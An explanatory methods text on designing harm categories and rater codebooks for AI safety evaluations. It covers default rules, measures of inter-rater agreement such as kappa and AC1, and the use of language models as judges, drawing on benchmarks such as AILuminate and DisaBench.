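A developer can learn more about what to fix from a fine-grained list, but each category then contains fewer items. If an evaluator expects a violation rate of about 7% and wants a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, each category needs about 625 prompts. AILuminate's 12 categories would need about 7,500 prompts in total, which is fewer than the benchmark has, while the 314 categories of AIR 2024 would need about 196,000.

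Coarse categories hide differences between the harms they contain. In AILuminate, the nonviolent crimes category includes fraud, vandalism, drug making, hacking and labour trafficking. If a chatbot fails 10% of the prompts in this category, all the failures could involve hacking, and the developer couldn't tell from the score.

Most evaluators should probably record fine categories and report coarse ones. An analyst can always combine fine categories later, but would have to go back to the material to split a coarse one. ICECI's core module can record that an injury happened at home, and an additional module can record the room. ATBench groups its eight risk sources into four families. Recording fine categories only works if raters can tell them apart. The annotators in Li and colleagues' study agreed less often on failure modes, where the categories are closest in meaning, than on the other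 two axes. Pittaras and McGregor kept their categories general for now so that each would apply to many incidents. For example, they included "clustering" but not the particular algorithm.

A rating records severity better than extra categories do. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each incident's severity in each of 13 harm categories, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". This avoids defining a minor and a major version of each harm. But "negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a reader cannot tell a slight financial loss from none.

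### One label or several

Many cases involve more than one harm. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that wrongly accused thousands of families. It pushed many of them into debt, which is a financial loss, and it disproportionately accused immigrants, which is differential treatment. A rater who may use only one label can record only one of these harms.

Li and colleagues nevertheless require one primary label per axis, to keep results for each category stable. Raters first identify the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe, then the dominant mistake through which the agent realised that risk, and finally the main consequence. If several labels seem plausible, raters choose the one most central to the main causal chain. With one label per axis, the totals on each axis add up to the number of unsafe trajectories. Li and colleagues acknowledge that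 a case with several causes may lose valid secondary labels.

Pittaras and McGregor allow several labels per incident and recorded an average of 3.78 technical causes for each. If they published the share of incidents with each cause, the shares would add up to 378%. This is fine as long as readers know it. A pie chart of the labels would instead show each cause's share of all labels, so a cause present in every incident would get only about a quarter of the pie. MIT also allows several harms per incident and warns that its counts overlap.

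Recording every label that applies and marking one as primary lets an analyst use either the primary label alone or all of them. Rismani and colleagues did this by recording a primary harm and, where present, a secondary harm for each measure. It takes raters a little longer, but less time than recoding everything when someone asks a question that can't be answered from single labels.

### "Other" and "unspecified"

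Residual categories need definitions too. Hoffmann and Frase use "other" for harms that "do not fall neatly into one of the defined harm categories". A case that fits two categories does not fall neatly into one either, so raters who read this literally would put it under "other", while the rest would choose one of the two categories.

It helps to give raters separate codes for the different reasons why a case can be hard to place. In the running example, which has no privacy category, the codebook might contain these:

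| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other | The rater understands the response, and no category covers it | The chatbot gives out a stranger's home address |
| Unspecified | The response lacks the detail needed to choose | The chatbot agrees to help with "the plan we discussed", and the transcript does not include that discussion |
| Conflicting | There is enough detail, but it points in different directions | The user calls the same plan a burglary in one sentence and a film scene in the next |

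A case that clearly fits two categories gets none of these codes, because precedence rules should decide it.

Injury data show why it is useful to separate "other" from "unknown". When Ahmadian and colleagues recorded what 322 patients were doing when they were hurt, 85 activities were coded "other", such as walking or sitting, and only 6 were coded "unknown". The raters knew what those 85 patients were doing, but the list had no categories for it. For the object that caused the injury, 34 cases were unknown and 25 were other, so better interviewing might have helped more than a longer list. A single residual category would have hidden this difference. Miller and colleagues similarly divided their 55 undetermined shootings into 36 that lacked information and 19 with credible but conflicting evidence.

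### Definitions, exclusions and precedence

With a good definition, raters know what to look for and what to leave out. AILuminate's self-harm category covers suicide, cutting and disordered eating, and it excludes activities in which injury is not the aim, such as smoking or extreme sports. Its defamation category covers living people, and raters may accept false and damaging claims about anyone dead for at least 25 years. Someone who died ten years ago is apparently in neither group. The intellectual property definition is much weaker. It makes a response unacceptable if it "may violate the intellectual property rights of some party", which doesn't help a rater decide whether it does.

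Developers can make a definition easier to apply by replacing a judgement with a simple check, but this may change what they measure. AILuminate's raters judge medical, legal, financial and electoral advice by whether it carries a disclaimer, regardless of whether it seems true. Two raters will usually agree on whether a disclaimer is present, but a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose can pass by adding "consult your doctor". Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they leave accuracy out, but a reader who sees a good score for "specialized advice" may assume that the advice was good.

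Incident taxonomies need rules about which incidents to include. Hoffmann and Frase require that the harm would not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. They exclude a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall, because staff had failed to set the train's brakes after a maintenance check. They include a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, because the car's software struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians. Raters probably learn more from two examples like these than from another paragraph of definition.

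Precedence rules determine which category a case goes in when it fits two. AILuminate needs few of them because its raters never choose between categories. Anyone who uses its definitions to give each response a single label will have to add more.

| Response | AILuminate's categories | Possible rule for a single label |
|---|---|---|
| Helps plan an attack on a mosque and demeans Muslims | Violent crimes and hate | Violent crimes takes precedence |
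| Explains how to set fire to an occupied house | Nonviolent crimes, which include arson, and probably violent crimes | If the aim is to hurt people, use violent crimes |
| Explains how to make an illegal gun and shoot a neighbour with it | Nonviolent crimes for making the gun, violent crimes for the shooting | Use the most serious crime the response assists |
| Writes an explicit message to a colleague who has asked the user to stop | Sex-related crimes, which include harassment, and possibly sexual content | Check the crime categories before sexual content |

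Hate-motivated violence is hard to classify because the categories mix motive with action. Ghosh and colleagues put hate-motivated crimes under violent or nonviolent crimes, depending on the act. Their hate category covers responses that demean or dehumanise people because of sensitive characteristics. A response that helps plan an attack on a mosque without demeaning anyone therefore belongs only under violent crimes, whatever the user's motive.

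The choice of rule changes the results. Suppose 4 of the 14 hate violations in the running example also endorse violence. If violent crime takes precedence, the hate rate falls from 7% to 5.1% (10 of 196), and the violent crime rate rises from 4% to 5.5% (14 of 254). The hate rate then excludes hate that endorses violence, the most dangerous kind. An evaluator can defend this choice but should state it beside the score.

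Ghosh and colleagues put nonviolent crimes, including arson and the illegal manufacture of firearms, in a group of "nonphysical hazards", which they describe as unlikely to cause physical harm. Someone who adds up the physical categories to see how often a chatbot helps people hurt each other will therefore miss responses that help with arson or making illegal guns. "Nonviolent" describes the legal type of offence reasonably well but is a poor guide to the danger. Explosives are also hard to classify. Cluster munitions count as indiscriminate weapons and illegal firearms as nonviolent crimes, but a pipe bomb does not clearly fit either category.

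Sexual content needs a precedence rule because Ghosh and colleagues let operators exclude that category where explicit text is a legitimate feature of the product. If raters have filed a harassing message under sexual content, excluding the category removes that message from the results along with the harmless erotica. Raters can prevent this by checking the crime categories first. They may also need to settle the category before judging the response, because the standards differ. A response is allowed to describe a sex crime against an adult, but not the sexual abuse of someone under 18.

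Nobody foresees all such cases. Miller and colleagues started from the codebooks of an existing system for tracking violent deaths and revised their manual as they read the charts. When two reviewers disagreed because the guidance was ambiguous, the team changed the manual and rechecked every earlier case the change might affect. Without that last step, a dataset contains cases coded under several versions of the rules, and nobody can tell which version was used for which case.

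### Default rules

Even with good definitions, raters can't classify some cases because the necessary information is missing. A default rule specifies what they should record when that happens. Coders in American hospitals must record an injury of unspecified intent as accidental, and Miller and colleagues found that hospitals had recorded 28% of gunshot assaults as accidents.

Their study covered the years 2008 to 2019, but the 1,227 cases behind the 28% date from October 2015 onwards, when hospitals began using ICD-10-CM and its default of "accident". The researchers considered three possible explanations for the errors. Coders might have misunderstood a definition, for instance by treating a bystander hit in a gunfight as the victim of an accident. They might have fallen back on "accident" when a chart only hinted at an assault. Or they might have chosen "accident" even when the chart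 described an assault outright. This is how the hospitals' codes compared with the researchers' own reading of the charts:

| Researchers' judgement | Hospital code: accident | Hospital code: assault | Any other code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 148 | 8 | 12 | 168 |
| Assault | 234 | 555 | 48 | 837 |
| Self-harm | 9 | 0 | 115 | 124 |
| Shot by police | 9 | 2 | 32 | 43 |
| Undetermined | 32 | 16 | 7 | 55 |
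| Total | 432 | 581 | 214 | 1,227 |

Coders recorded far more assaults as accidents than the reverse, and only about a third of the cases recorded as accidents in the hospital data were actually accidents. When the chart only implied an assault, coders recorded 35% of the assaults as accidents, compared with 22% when the chart was explicit. That gap is consistent with coders falling back on the default. For the remaining errors, Miller and colleagues point to incentives. Hospitals hire these coders mainly for billing, and nobody gets paid for the code that records intent.

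The 28% depends partly on the researchers' own rule for inferring intent. In 398 of the 837 assaults, they inferred it from circumstances, such as several people being wounded or the patient being shot while walking down the street. Some of those inferences may be wrong. The North Carolina researchers, who used a similar rule, note that a patient might report a drive-by shooting after accidentally shooting themselves. But the 22% doesn't depend on such inferences, because it comes from charts with explicit evidence.

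Coders correctly identified 77% of assaults before October 2015 and 66% afterwards. The comparison is rough because the older records came from only two of the three hospitals, but it suggests that the new default made an existing problem worse.

The mistakes also distort comparisons between groups. Black patients made up 14% of the people the researchers judged to have been shot by accident, but 32% of those the hospitals recorded that way. An analyst who used the hospital codes to plan a gun safety campaign would aim much of it at the wrong people.

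The pattern was stronger in North Carolina. Among 3,401 ambulance cases that researchers could match to emergency department records, the emergency department codes identified only 18% of the assaults, and fewer than one in five of the injuries coded as accidents were actually accidents. The default cannot explain every missed assault, because a quarter of the emergency department records had no code for a firearm injury.

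#### Why more data does not help

Suppose raters code every clear case correctly and put every unclear case in the default category. Let *u* be the share of all cases that are unclear, and *d* the share of those unclear cases that really belong in the default category. The default then inflates that category's share of all cases by

*u* × (1 − *d*)

The number of cases does not appear in the formula, so adding cases does not reduce the error. If 30% of gunshot charts were unclear and 14% of those shootings were accidents, as in Miller and colleagues' whole sample, coding every unclear chart as an accident by default would overstate the share of accidents by about 26 percentage points.

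The formula also helps with the argument over which default to choose. Miller and colleagues think coding would improve if the default were "assault", the most likely intent. With their 68% share of assaults, and again with 30% of charts unclear, that default would overstate assaults by about 10 points, which is an improvement. The North Carolina researchers object that changing the default replaces one misclassification with another. Assaults made up only 51% of their statewide cases, so the same default would overstate them by about 15 points. They are right that the change would still misclassify cases, but a smaller error is better. A default of "unspecified" would inflate neither category but would leave both counts too low.

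AILuminate's rule of assuming benign intent in ambiguous cases has the same kind of effect. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 responses in the running example were ambiguous, and the raters marked all 40 as not violating when 10 of them broke the rules. The true violation rate is 8%, but the evaluator reports 7%. With 1,000 responses, the 95% interval runs from about 5.4% to 8.6%, which includes the true rate. With 10,000 responses and the same rate of coding errors, it runs from 6.5% to 7.5%, which doesn't. The larger test makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong number, and the manager who promised to release only below 8% now seems to have strong evidence for releasing the model.

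The error may matter less for rankings. Ghosh and colleagues grade most chatbots relative to a reference system, and they argue that errors by their automatic raters affect both and so largely cancel. Errors from the benign default would cancel only if both systems gave ambiguous responses equally often. A chatbot that gives hints where another gives plain instructions would benefit from the default. The automatic raters tend to err in the opposite direction, by calling acceptable responses violations, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to be the same size.

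Sometimes a default is unavoidable. Hoffmann sorts AI incidents into intentional and unintentional harm, and assumes that borderline cases were unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise. Outsiders rarely know what a developer intended, so a researcher working from news reports probably has no better option. But like the hospitals' default, this assumption favors unintentional harm, so it probably makes deliberate harm look rarer than it is.

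Evaluators can limit the damage by recording when raters used the default. Pittaras and McGregor's "potential" label does something like this. Li and colleagues tested a model for screening chatbot responses, Qwen3Guard, that similarly has a "controversial" verdict between safe and unsafe. If the 40 ambiguous responses in the running example were marked, the evaluator could report a range from 7% (if all 40 were harmless) to 11% (if none were). A more careful reviewer could then read the 40 responses and replace the range with an estimate.

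## Testing whether people assign the same categories

The basic test of a codebook is to give the same cases to two people who can't see each other's answers, and count how often they agree. The counting needs care because the cases that matter are rare in most AI evaluations.

### How to run the test

Evaluators start by choosing the cases. In the running example, 70 of the 1,000 responses broke the rules and only 9 of those concerned self-harm, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one self-harm violation. A better sample would include all 70 violating responses and, say, 130 of the other 930 chosen at random. Each of those 130 represents about seven responses, so the evaluator has to weight them to match before quoting a figure for the whole test. The DSM-5 field trials similarly sampled patients at random within groups to make their estimates more precise (*DSM-5 Field Trials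 in the United States and Canada, Part I*, 2013). The sample should also include some borderline cases, such as responses that fit two categories. Evaluators should report those separately, since they will lower the average agreement.

Next, raters train on practice cases that will not appear in the test. They should get about as much training as raters will get in ordinary use. For *Evaluation Blindness*, a taxonomy of failures in AI systems, Bajaj (2026) gave a second rater only the category definitions and incident descriptions, with no examples or discussion. This tests the written definitions more strictly than most projects do.

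The raters then work alone. They should not see a suggested label either, because people tend to accept a label that looks reasonable.

The evaluator calculates agreement for each category by treating it as a yes-or-no question (for example, hate or not hate), and tabulates which categories the raters confused. If two raters disagree about 60 responses, and in 45 of them one rater chose violent crime and the other chose nonviolent crime, a single rule about threats might resolve most of the disagreements.

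Someone then has to read the cases where raters disagreed. A rater may have misread the response, the transcript may lack a necessary detail, or the codebook may allow two readings. The raters may also understand the codebook in the same way and still judge the response differently. Rewording the codebook helps only when it allows two readings, so it is worth sorting the disagreements by cause first.

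After revising the codebook, the evaluator tests it again on fresh cases, because raters who have just discussed the old cases will agree on them whether or not the new wording is better.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two raters score 1,000 responses from a safer version of the chatbot. They agree that 20 are violating and 940 are fine. They disagree on the other 40, and each rater marks 20 as violating that the other considers fine.

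Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which the raters agree, here 96%. Two raters who marked nearly everything as fine without reading it would also agree most of the time. The other three measures are designed to correct for this.

Cohen's kappa is

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To find *P*ₑ, multiply the two raters' shares for each category and add up the products. Both raters marked 4% of responses as violating and 96% as fine, so

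*P*ₑ = 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.923

κ = (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) = 0.48

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different *P*ₑ. For *K* categories, where π is the average of the two raters' shares for a category,

*P*ₑ = [sum of π × (1 − π) over all categories] / (*K* − 1)

With two categories, this gives a chance agreement of 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.077, so AC1 is (0.96 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077) = 0.96.

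The two statistics differ because they are based on different assumptions about guessing. Kappa compares the raters' agreement with what would be expected if both guessed on every case, each choosing categories at their own usual rates. AC1 assumes that raters guess only on difficult cases, and it treats a lopsided split between categories as evidence that few cases are difficult.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected after shuffling all the verdicts among the cases. Alpha is also 0.48 here. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works with any number of raters and with missing verdicts. On an ordered scale, such as severity from 0 to 3, it can also count a one-point difference as less serious than a three-point one.

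The next table compares this example with two others in which the raters also agree on 96% of responses. The last column shows how often one rater marks a response as violating when the other does.

| Both violating | Both fine | Split | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 940 | 40 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.96 | 50% |
| 480 | 480 | 40 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 96% |
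| 0 | 960 | 40 | 96% | −0.02 | 0.96 | 0% |

Statisticians often call the gap between the first two rows the prevalence paradox. For harm evaluation it looks like a useful warning, although some statisticians treat it as a defect of kappa. In the first row, the raters disagreed on 40 of the 60 responses that either of them marked as violating. In the last row, the raters never agreed on a violation, and AC1 is still 0.96.

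*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find and sort 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms. As one check, two researchers judged whether the model's summaries of 100 posts were factual. They agreed on 92%, with a kappa of 0.29 and an AC1 of 0.91. Rowe and colleagues consider the kappa misleadingly low and the AC1 a sign of strong reliability. But together the three figures imply that at least one researcher rejected about 10 summaries, and that both rejected only about 2 of those. The AC1 is high because both researchers accepted most of the summaries, so it is weak evidence that they could recognise a bad one.

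### What to report

Publishing the full table of verdicts (20, 940, 20 and 20 in the example) lets readers calculate any statistic they prefer. When many categories make the table large, a reasonable substitute is to report percentage agreement, kappa and AC1 for each category, plus agreement on violations. An overall figure alone can hide a category that raters cannot apply.

Each rater's totals also matter. If one rater finds violations in 2% of responses and the other in 6%, they are applying different standards, and the published rate depends on whom the evaluator hired. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* describes a similar problem in psychiatry. A joint US–UK project about fifty years ago found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than their British colleagues. Embarrassment over this difference was one reason later diagnostic manuals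 adopted explicit criteria for each disorder.

Readers also need to know how the evaluator chose the cases, who the raters were and what they could see. The evaluator should calculate agreement from the ratings made before the raters discussed their disagreements, because resolving every disagreement automatically brings agreement to 100%.

None of these statistics measures accuracy. If hospital coders all follow a rule to record unexplained shootings as accidents, they will agree with each other but misclassify some assaults.

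### How many cases are enough

Bajaj's second rater labelled 20 incidents and matched the author on all of them, which gives a kappa of 1.00. Bajaj calls this strong evidence that the taxonomy is unambiguous enough for experts to apply consistently.

Agreement on all 20 incidents is too little evidence to show that the two raters would agree perfectly in the long run. Raters with a true agreement rate of only 83% would still match on 20 out of 20 about once in 40 tries, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 83% to 100%. Given how Bajaj's incidents were spread across categories, 83% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.79, which is good but far from perfect. The raters would have needed to agree on 72 incidents in a row to rule out a true rate below 95%.

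The evidence for individual categories is even weaker. The 20 incidents covered only five of the six categories, with about four incidents in each, and four agreements out of four are compatible with a true agreement rate of 40%. Bajaj reports that the second rater found four of the incidents ambiguous but chose the same label as the first rater. Two of these involved invented legal advice or citations, which could count as a fault in the model or as a compliance failure. Both raters classified them by consequence. A third rater might not, so the codebook should probably include this as a rule.

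A large sample can also give an imprecise kappa if it contains few violations. In the running example, the raters scored 1,000 responses, but only 60 were labeled "violating" by any rater. The 95% interval for the kappa of 0.48 therefore runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.62. Evaluators planning a test should estimate how many violations the sample will contain, since adding more harmless responses barely narrows the interval.

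### Injury codes: moderate on average, uneven underneath

Paleczny and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of the ICD-10 injury codes, published between 2006 and 2023. Only nine reported Cohen's kappa. The mean kappa was 0.672, and the reviewers concluded that the codes perform only moderately well overall.

The mean hides large differences between types of injury. Sensitivity in this table is the share of real cases that received the right code. A researcher usually judged whether the code was right by rereading the patient's chart.

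| Type of injury | Mean kappa | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and pedestrian | 0.93 | 73.8% |
| Abuse | 0.82 | 55.6% |
| Poisoning | 0.74 | 84.4% |
| Spinal cord | 0.65 | 36.4% |
| Several types studied together | 0.56 | 65.8% |
| Lower limbs | 0.54 | 53.7% |
| Self-harm | 0.48 | 35.5% |

The headline figure of 0.672 is the unweighted average of these seven kappas, so it depends on which injuries researchers studied and does not predict how well coders would agree on a typical day's patients. Across all types of injury, mean sensitivity was 61.6%. Of the cases that received a given code, 74.9% belonged there.

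Coders agree most on transport injuries, where the facts are usually plain from the chart, and least on self-harm, where they have to judge what the patient intended. AI evaluators should probably likewise expect good agreement on whether a response contains a home address and much less on whether it was meant to manipulate.

Coders can agree with each other and still miss many of the cases they are supposed to count. For abuse, kappa was 0.82, though this comes from a single study, and the codes missed an average of 44% of the cases that reviewers identified. The comparison is loose because the kappas and sensitivities come largely from different hospitals.

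Individual kappas also varied a lot within types, ranging from 0.26 to 0.95 for lower limb injuries. An evaluator who borrows a taxonomy and quotes its published kappa assumes that their own raters and material resemble the original ones.

### The DSM-5 trials and the argument over "reliable enough"

The DSM-5 field trials are the most carefully planned agreement study discussed here. Clinicians at each site used their usual interview methods. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III* reports that the second interview took place between four hours and two weeks after the first. The organisers decided in advance to aim for a standard error below 0.1, which means a margin of error of at most about 0.2 either way.

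Psychiatric News (2012), the American Psychiatric Association's newspaper, quotes David Kupfer, who led the revision, as saying that the trials looked at diagnoses that were new or had changed significantly. The manual's many other disorders were published without a new test of this kind.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports results as intraclass kappas, which are similar to Cohen's kappa but treat the two clinicians as interchangeable. The trials produced precise enough estimates for 23 diagnoses. The last column of the table gives a common set of labels for roughly the same ranges, taken from *Validity and reliability of the Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview in Sub-Saharan Africa*.

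| Kappa | Diagnoses | DSM-5 trials' label | Common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.79 | 5 | Very good | Substantial |
| 0.40 to 0.59 | 9 | Good | Moderate |
| 0.20 to 0.39 | 6 | Questionable | Fair |
| Below 0.20 | 3 | Unacceptable | None to slight |

Agreement was high for post-traumatic stress disorder, with a kappa of 0.67, and *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published alongside the results, also rates agreement on autism as very good. For major depressive disorder, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, kappa was only 0.28. According to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, critics of the trials were quick to cite figures like this one.

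Before the results came out, the trials' designers had already warned that people's standards for agreement were too high. They said a kappa above 0.8 would be almost miraculous, 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. They pointed to other parts of medicine where doctors examine the same patient twice. Kappas were between 0.36 and 0.60 for diagnosing anaemia by looking at the inside of the eyelid, and around 0.4 for skin infections in children.

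*Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter to the journal that published this argument, objected that a few low results do not make a standard. The researchers who studied the skin infections had themselves called their agreement poor, and an older, widely used scale treats any kappa below 0.4 as poor. The designers replied that the dispute was only about kappas from 0.2 to 0.4, which might be acceptable for rare disorders, where a little random error lowers kappa a lot.

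That reply is right about the arithmetic, as the running example shows, but it doesn't explain the low kappa for depression, which is not rare. The designers had a better point about method. According to Psychiatric News, earlier trials usually had several raters review the same material at the same time, which is an easier test than the separate interviews used for DSM-5. Comparing kappas from the two designs directly would therefore be unfair to DSM-5.

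So a kappa of 0.28 was "acceptable", "questionable", "fair" or "poor", depending on the scale. The usual cutoff of 0.60 is arbitrary, according to the study that lists the common labels. AI evaluators would do better to base their standard on the decision they need to make. In the running example, both raters report a violation rate of 4%, so a manager who only wants the overall rate may not mind that they disagree about which responses are violating. That disagreement should concern a developer who wants to retrain the chatbot on those responses, because half of the responses flagged by one rater were not flagged by the other. Whatever standard evaluators choose, they should write it down before they see the results.

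### What AI projects have found

Few AI projects publish agreement figures for their categories, and those that do have measured different things.

| Study | What the raters did | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisaBench | Judged responses harmful or safe | 72.8% | Kappa 0.31 |
| ATBench | Labelled the harm in agent trajectories | 84.7% with final labels | Not given |
| ATBench | Labelled the failure mode | 67.3% with final labels | Not given |
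| Reddit posts | Checked a model's category labels | 71.7% | Kappa 0.31, AC1 0.65 |
| Social impact reports | Scored the detail of reporting from 0 to 3 | 85.4% | Alpha 0.75 and 0.83 |

In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) tested how three language models treat disabled users. They developed twelve categories of harm together with disabled people, wrote 175 prompts and collected 525 responses. The four raters had lived experience that covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision. Two of them judged each response, and the two raters disagreed on 143 responses. The average kappa was 0.31, but it was only 0.18 for erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters) and 0.09 for pity and glorification. Raters agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping.

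The paper's totals imply that both raters called the same 67 responses harmful. Counting only those would give a harm rate of 12.8%, while counting every response that at least one rater found harmful would give 40%. Kim and colleagues had a fifth rater settle the disputes, which produced a rate of 23.6%. That rater decided 57 of the 124 harmful verdicts, or nearly half.

In the ATBench study, Li and colleagues asked three graduate students to label 50 unsafe trajectories from scratch and compared their labels with the benchmark's final ones. The match rate was 84.7% for both harms and risk sources, and 67.3% for failure modes. These figures don't measure how often the students agreed with each other. If two people each match the final label 67% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both match it in about 45% of cases. They would also agree whenever they made the same mistake,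 so their overall agreement is probably somewhat higher. Chance agreement should be fairly low with 10 harms and 14 failure modes, but it depends on how common each label is.

The final labels also have a weakness, because reviewers produced them by checking existing labels. The reviewers changed only 67 failure modes among 497 unsafe trajectories, or about 13%, while the students, who started from scratch, chose something other than the final label 33% of the time. The tasks differed somewhat, since reviewers only had to decide whether the evidence adequately supported a label, but the gap suggests that checking a label is a much less strict test than assigning one.

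The Reddit study has the same limitation. Rowe and colleagues asked two researchers whether all, some or none of the model's category labels were correct for each of 60 posts. The researchers agreed on 71.7% of the posts. With 60 posts, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Rowe and colleagues call the agreement modest and attribute this to vague posts and the fluid boundaries of AI harms. The researchers would probably have agreed less often if they had picked from the 59 possible labels themselves.

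*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports the best figures on rater agreement. Its raters read reports by developers and outside researchers and scored how much detail each gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Two people independently scored each of 390 items, giving identical scores 85.4% of the time and scores within one point of each other 96.2% of the time. The topic was fixed in advance, so the raters never had to choose a category. The study therefore shows that people can grade reports consistently on a clear four-point scale, but not that they can sort harms into categories equally well.

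These results are roughly what we would expect from the injury codes. People agree fairly well on concrete consequences and much less on categories that depend on interpretation. Unlike the DSM-5 trials, none of these studies repeated the whole encounter.

### When people disagree because they see harm differently

Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat disagreement about harm as error, as this section has done so far. In their view, different life experiences can lead two people to disagree about whether a response is harmful, even if both read it carefully and understand the rules. Forcing them to agree would then throw away information.

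In 2023, Lora Aroyo and colleagues at Google released DICES, a dataset in which dozens of people from varied backgrounds rated the safety of each chatbot conversation. The dataset keeps all their ratings, along with details such as age, gender and ethnicity. Analysts can therefore see whether a conversation that most people consider safe looks unsafe to a particular group, which a majority verdict would hide.

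Kim and colleagues argue that raters disagree about pity and erasure because disabled people themselves disagree about them, not because the guidelines are vague. Their main evidence is that raters using the same guidelines agreed on clear-cut harms such as dangerous advice. They also found that each rater gave the highest harm ratings to prompts in categories close to their own experience. Raters from Paris and London could also judge the same sentence differently, and both be right about their own communities, because "handicapped" is an official term in French and offensive in English.

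When the raters scored the prompts from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, they ranked the categories in almost exactly the same order, although their typical scores varied from 2 to 4 between raters. Much of their disagreement on that task was about how harmful a prompt had to be to get a given score.

A good reply to the argument from clear-cut cases is that a codebook that defines physical harm well and pity badly would also produce agreement on the first and disagreement on the second. The kappa of 0.09 is also imprecise, because it comes from 33 responses and its margin of error is probably several tenths. Raters disagreed most often on denial of human rights and advice about identity, not on pity. In those two categories, they disagreed on about a third of the responses. A category can have a very low kappa simply because few of its responses strike anyone as harmful, as in the running example.

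Kim and colleagues may well be right about pity, but their data cannot show whether they are. An evaluator should rewrite a definition that is unclear, but if people disagree because their values differ, rewriting will produce agreement only by taking one side. The resulting kappa will look like progress even though people's values have not changed.

### Finding out which it is

The easiest way for evaluators to find out why raters disagree is to ask two questions instead of one. For example, if a chatbot tells a wheelchair user that going to work every day is inspiring, raters first answer whether the response praises someone for an ordinary activity because of a disability, and then whether that is harmful. If they agree on the first question but disagree on the second, they understand the category but differ about its importance. If they disagree on the first, the definition needs revising.

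A second check is to give raters some of the same cases again a few weeks later. If raters match their own earlier answers 95% of the time but each other's only 70%, each is applying a stable standard. That standard could be a value or a private reading of the codebook, so the two-part question is still necessary. If raters match their own answers only 75% of the time, they probably can't tell what the codebook requires.

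With enough raters, evaluators can also compare groups, as DICES allows. Suppose ten people who have experienced depression and ten who have not rate the same 100 self-harm responses. If pairs of raters agree on 90% of responses within each group but 70% across groups, experience affects the ratings. If agreement is about 70% both within and across groups, it doesn't, and the disagreement more likely comes from an unclear definition. DisaBench had four raters, too few for this comparison.

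The last check is to revise the definition and retest it on fresh cases. If raters then agree more on the descriptive question, the old wording was the problem. If they still split on whether the response is harmful after two careful revisions, a third revision is unlikely to help.

Where values differ on a category, evaluators can either adopt a rule about whose judgement counts, such as that of people with the relevant disability, and state it beside the score, or publish the range of harm rates, which for DisaBench would be 12.8% to 40%. Either is better than relying on a single adjudicator. Kim and colleagues report that the fifth rater in DisaBench, who had experience in testing AI systems but no lived experience of disability, flagged fewer of the subtle harms than raters whose experience matched the category.

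A benchmark with a wide spread can still be useful for ranking models. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest harm rate of the three models and Phi-4 the lowest, whether Kim and colleagues counted only the undisputed responses or all of them. A buyer could use that order with some confidence to choose between the three. But a regulator who wanted to know how often Llama harms disabled users would first have to decide whose view of harm to use.

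## Using language models as raters

In the DisaBench study, five people rated 525 responses. AILuminate's official English test sends 12,000 prompts to every chatbot. If three people each spent 30 seconds rating every response, one chatbot would take 300 hours of work. Ghosh and colleagues therefore use language models as raters, as most large evaluations now do. They regard human ratings as the best evidence about any single response, but people are slow and their judgements are hard to repeat.

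A language model used as a rater is called a judge model, or judge. It has to recognise violations that the tested chatbot failed to avoid. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the judge need not be a better model than the chatbot. They consider judging the narrower task, because developers can train a judge for one set of rules and one known set of prompts.

### AILuminate's judges

AILuminate combines several judges, partly because a single one might favour chatbots from its own developer. Some are models that MLCommons fine-tuned on responses labelled by majority vote among three people. Others are general models with written instructions. MLCommons chose the combination mainly for repeatable results and a low rate of missed violations, and accepted more false alarms in return. It keeps the details secret because a developer could otherwise use the same judges to filter a chatbot's responses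 and earn a perfect score for a chatbot that isn't perfectly safe.

Ghosh and colleagues call judge error the largest source of error they have observed, but they give no error rates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a later benchmark from the same organisation, reports error rates for its own judges. It tests chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts rewritten to get around a model's safety training. The judges miss 16.4% of violating responses and flag 37.9% of acceptable ones, the best balance among the combinations MLCommons tried. Responses to jailbreaks are unusually hard to judge, since some are written in code or as stories, so AILuminate's judges may well do better on ordinary prompts.

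### Building a reference set

To measure such error rates, evaluators need a reference set of responses that both people and the judge have rated. They use it to calculate the judge's sensitivity (the share of real violations it flags) and specificity (the share of acceptable responses it passes). The jailbreak judges have a sensitivity of 83.6% and a specificity of 62.1%.

MLCommons built its reference set from 859 responses. Nine reviewers independently rated 40 of them and reached an agreement score of 0.88 on the final verdict. They agreed less on the two questions behind the verdict: whether the response treats the hazardous behaviour as acceptable (0.54) and whether it gives real help (0.63). A single reviewer rated the other 819.

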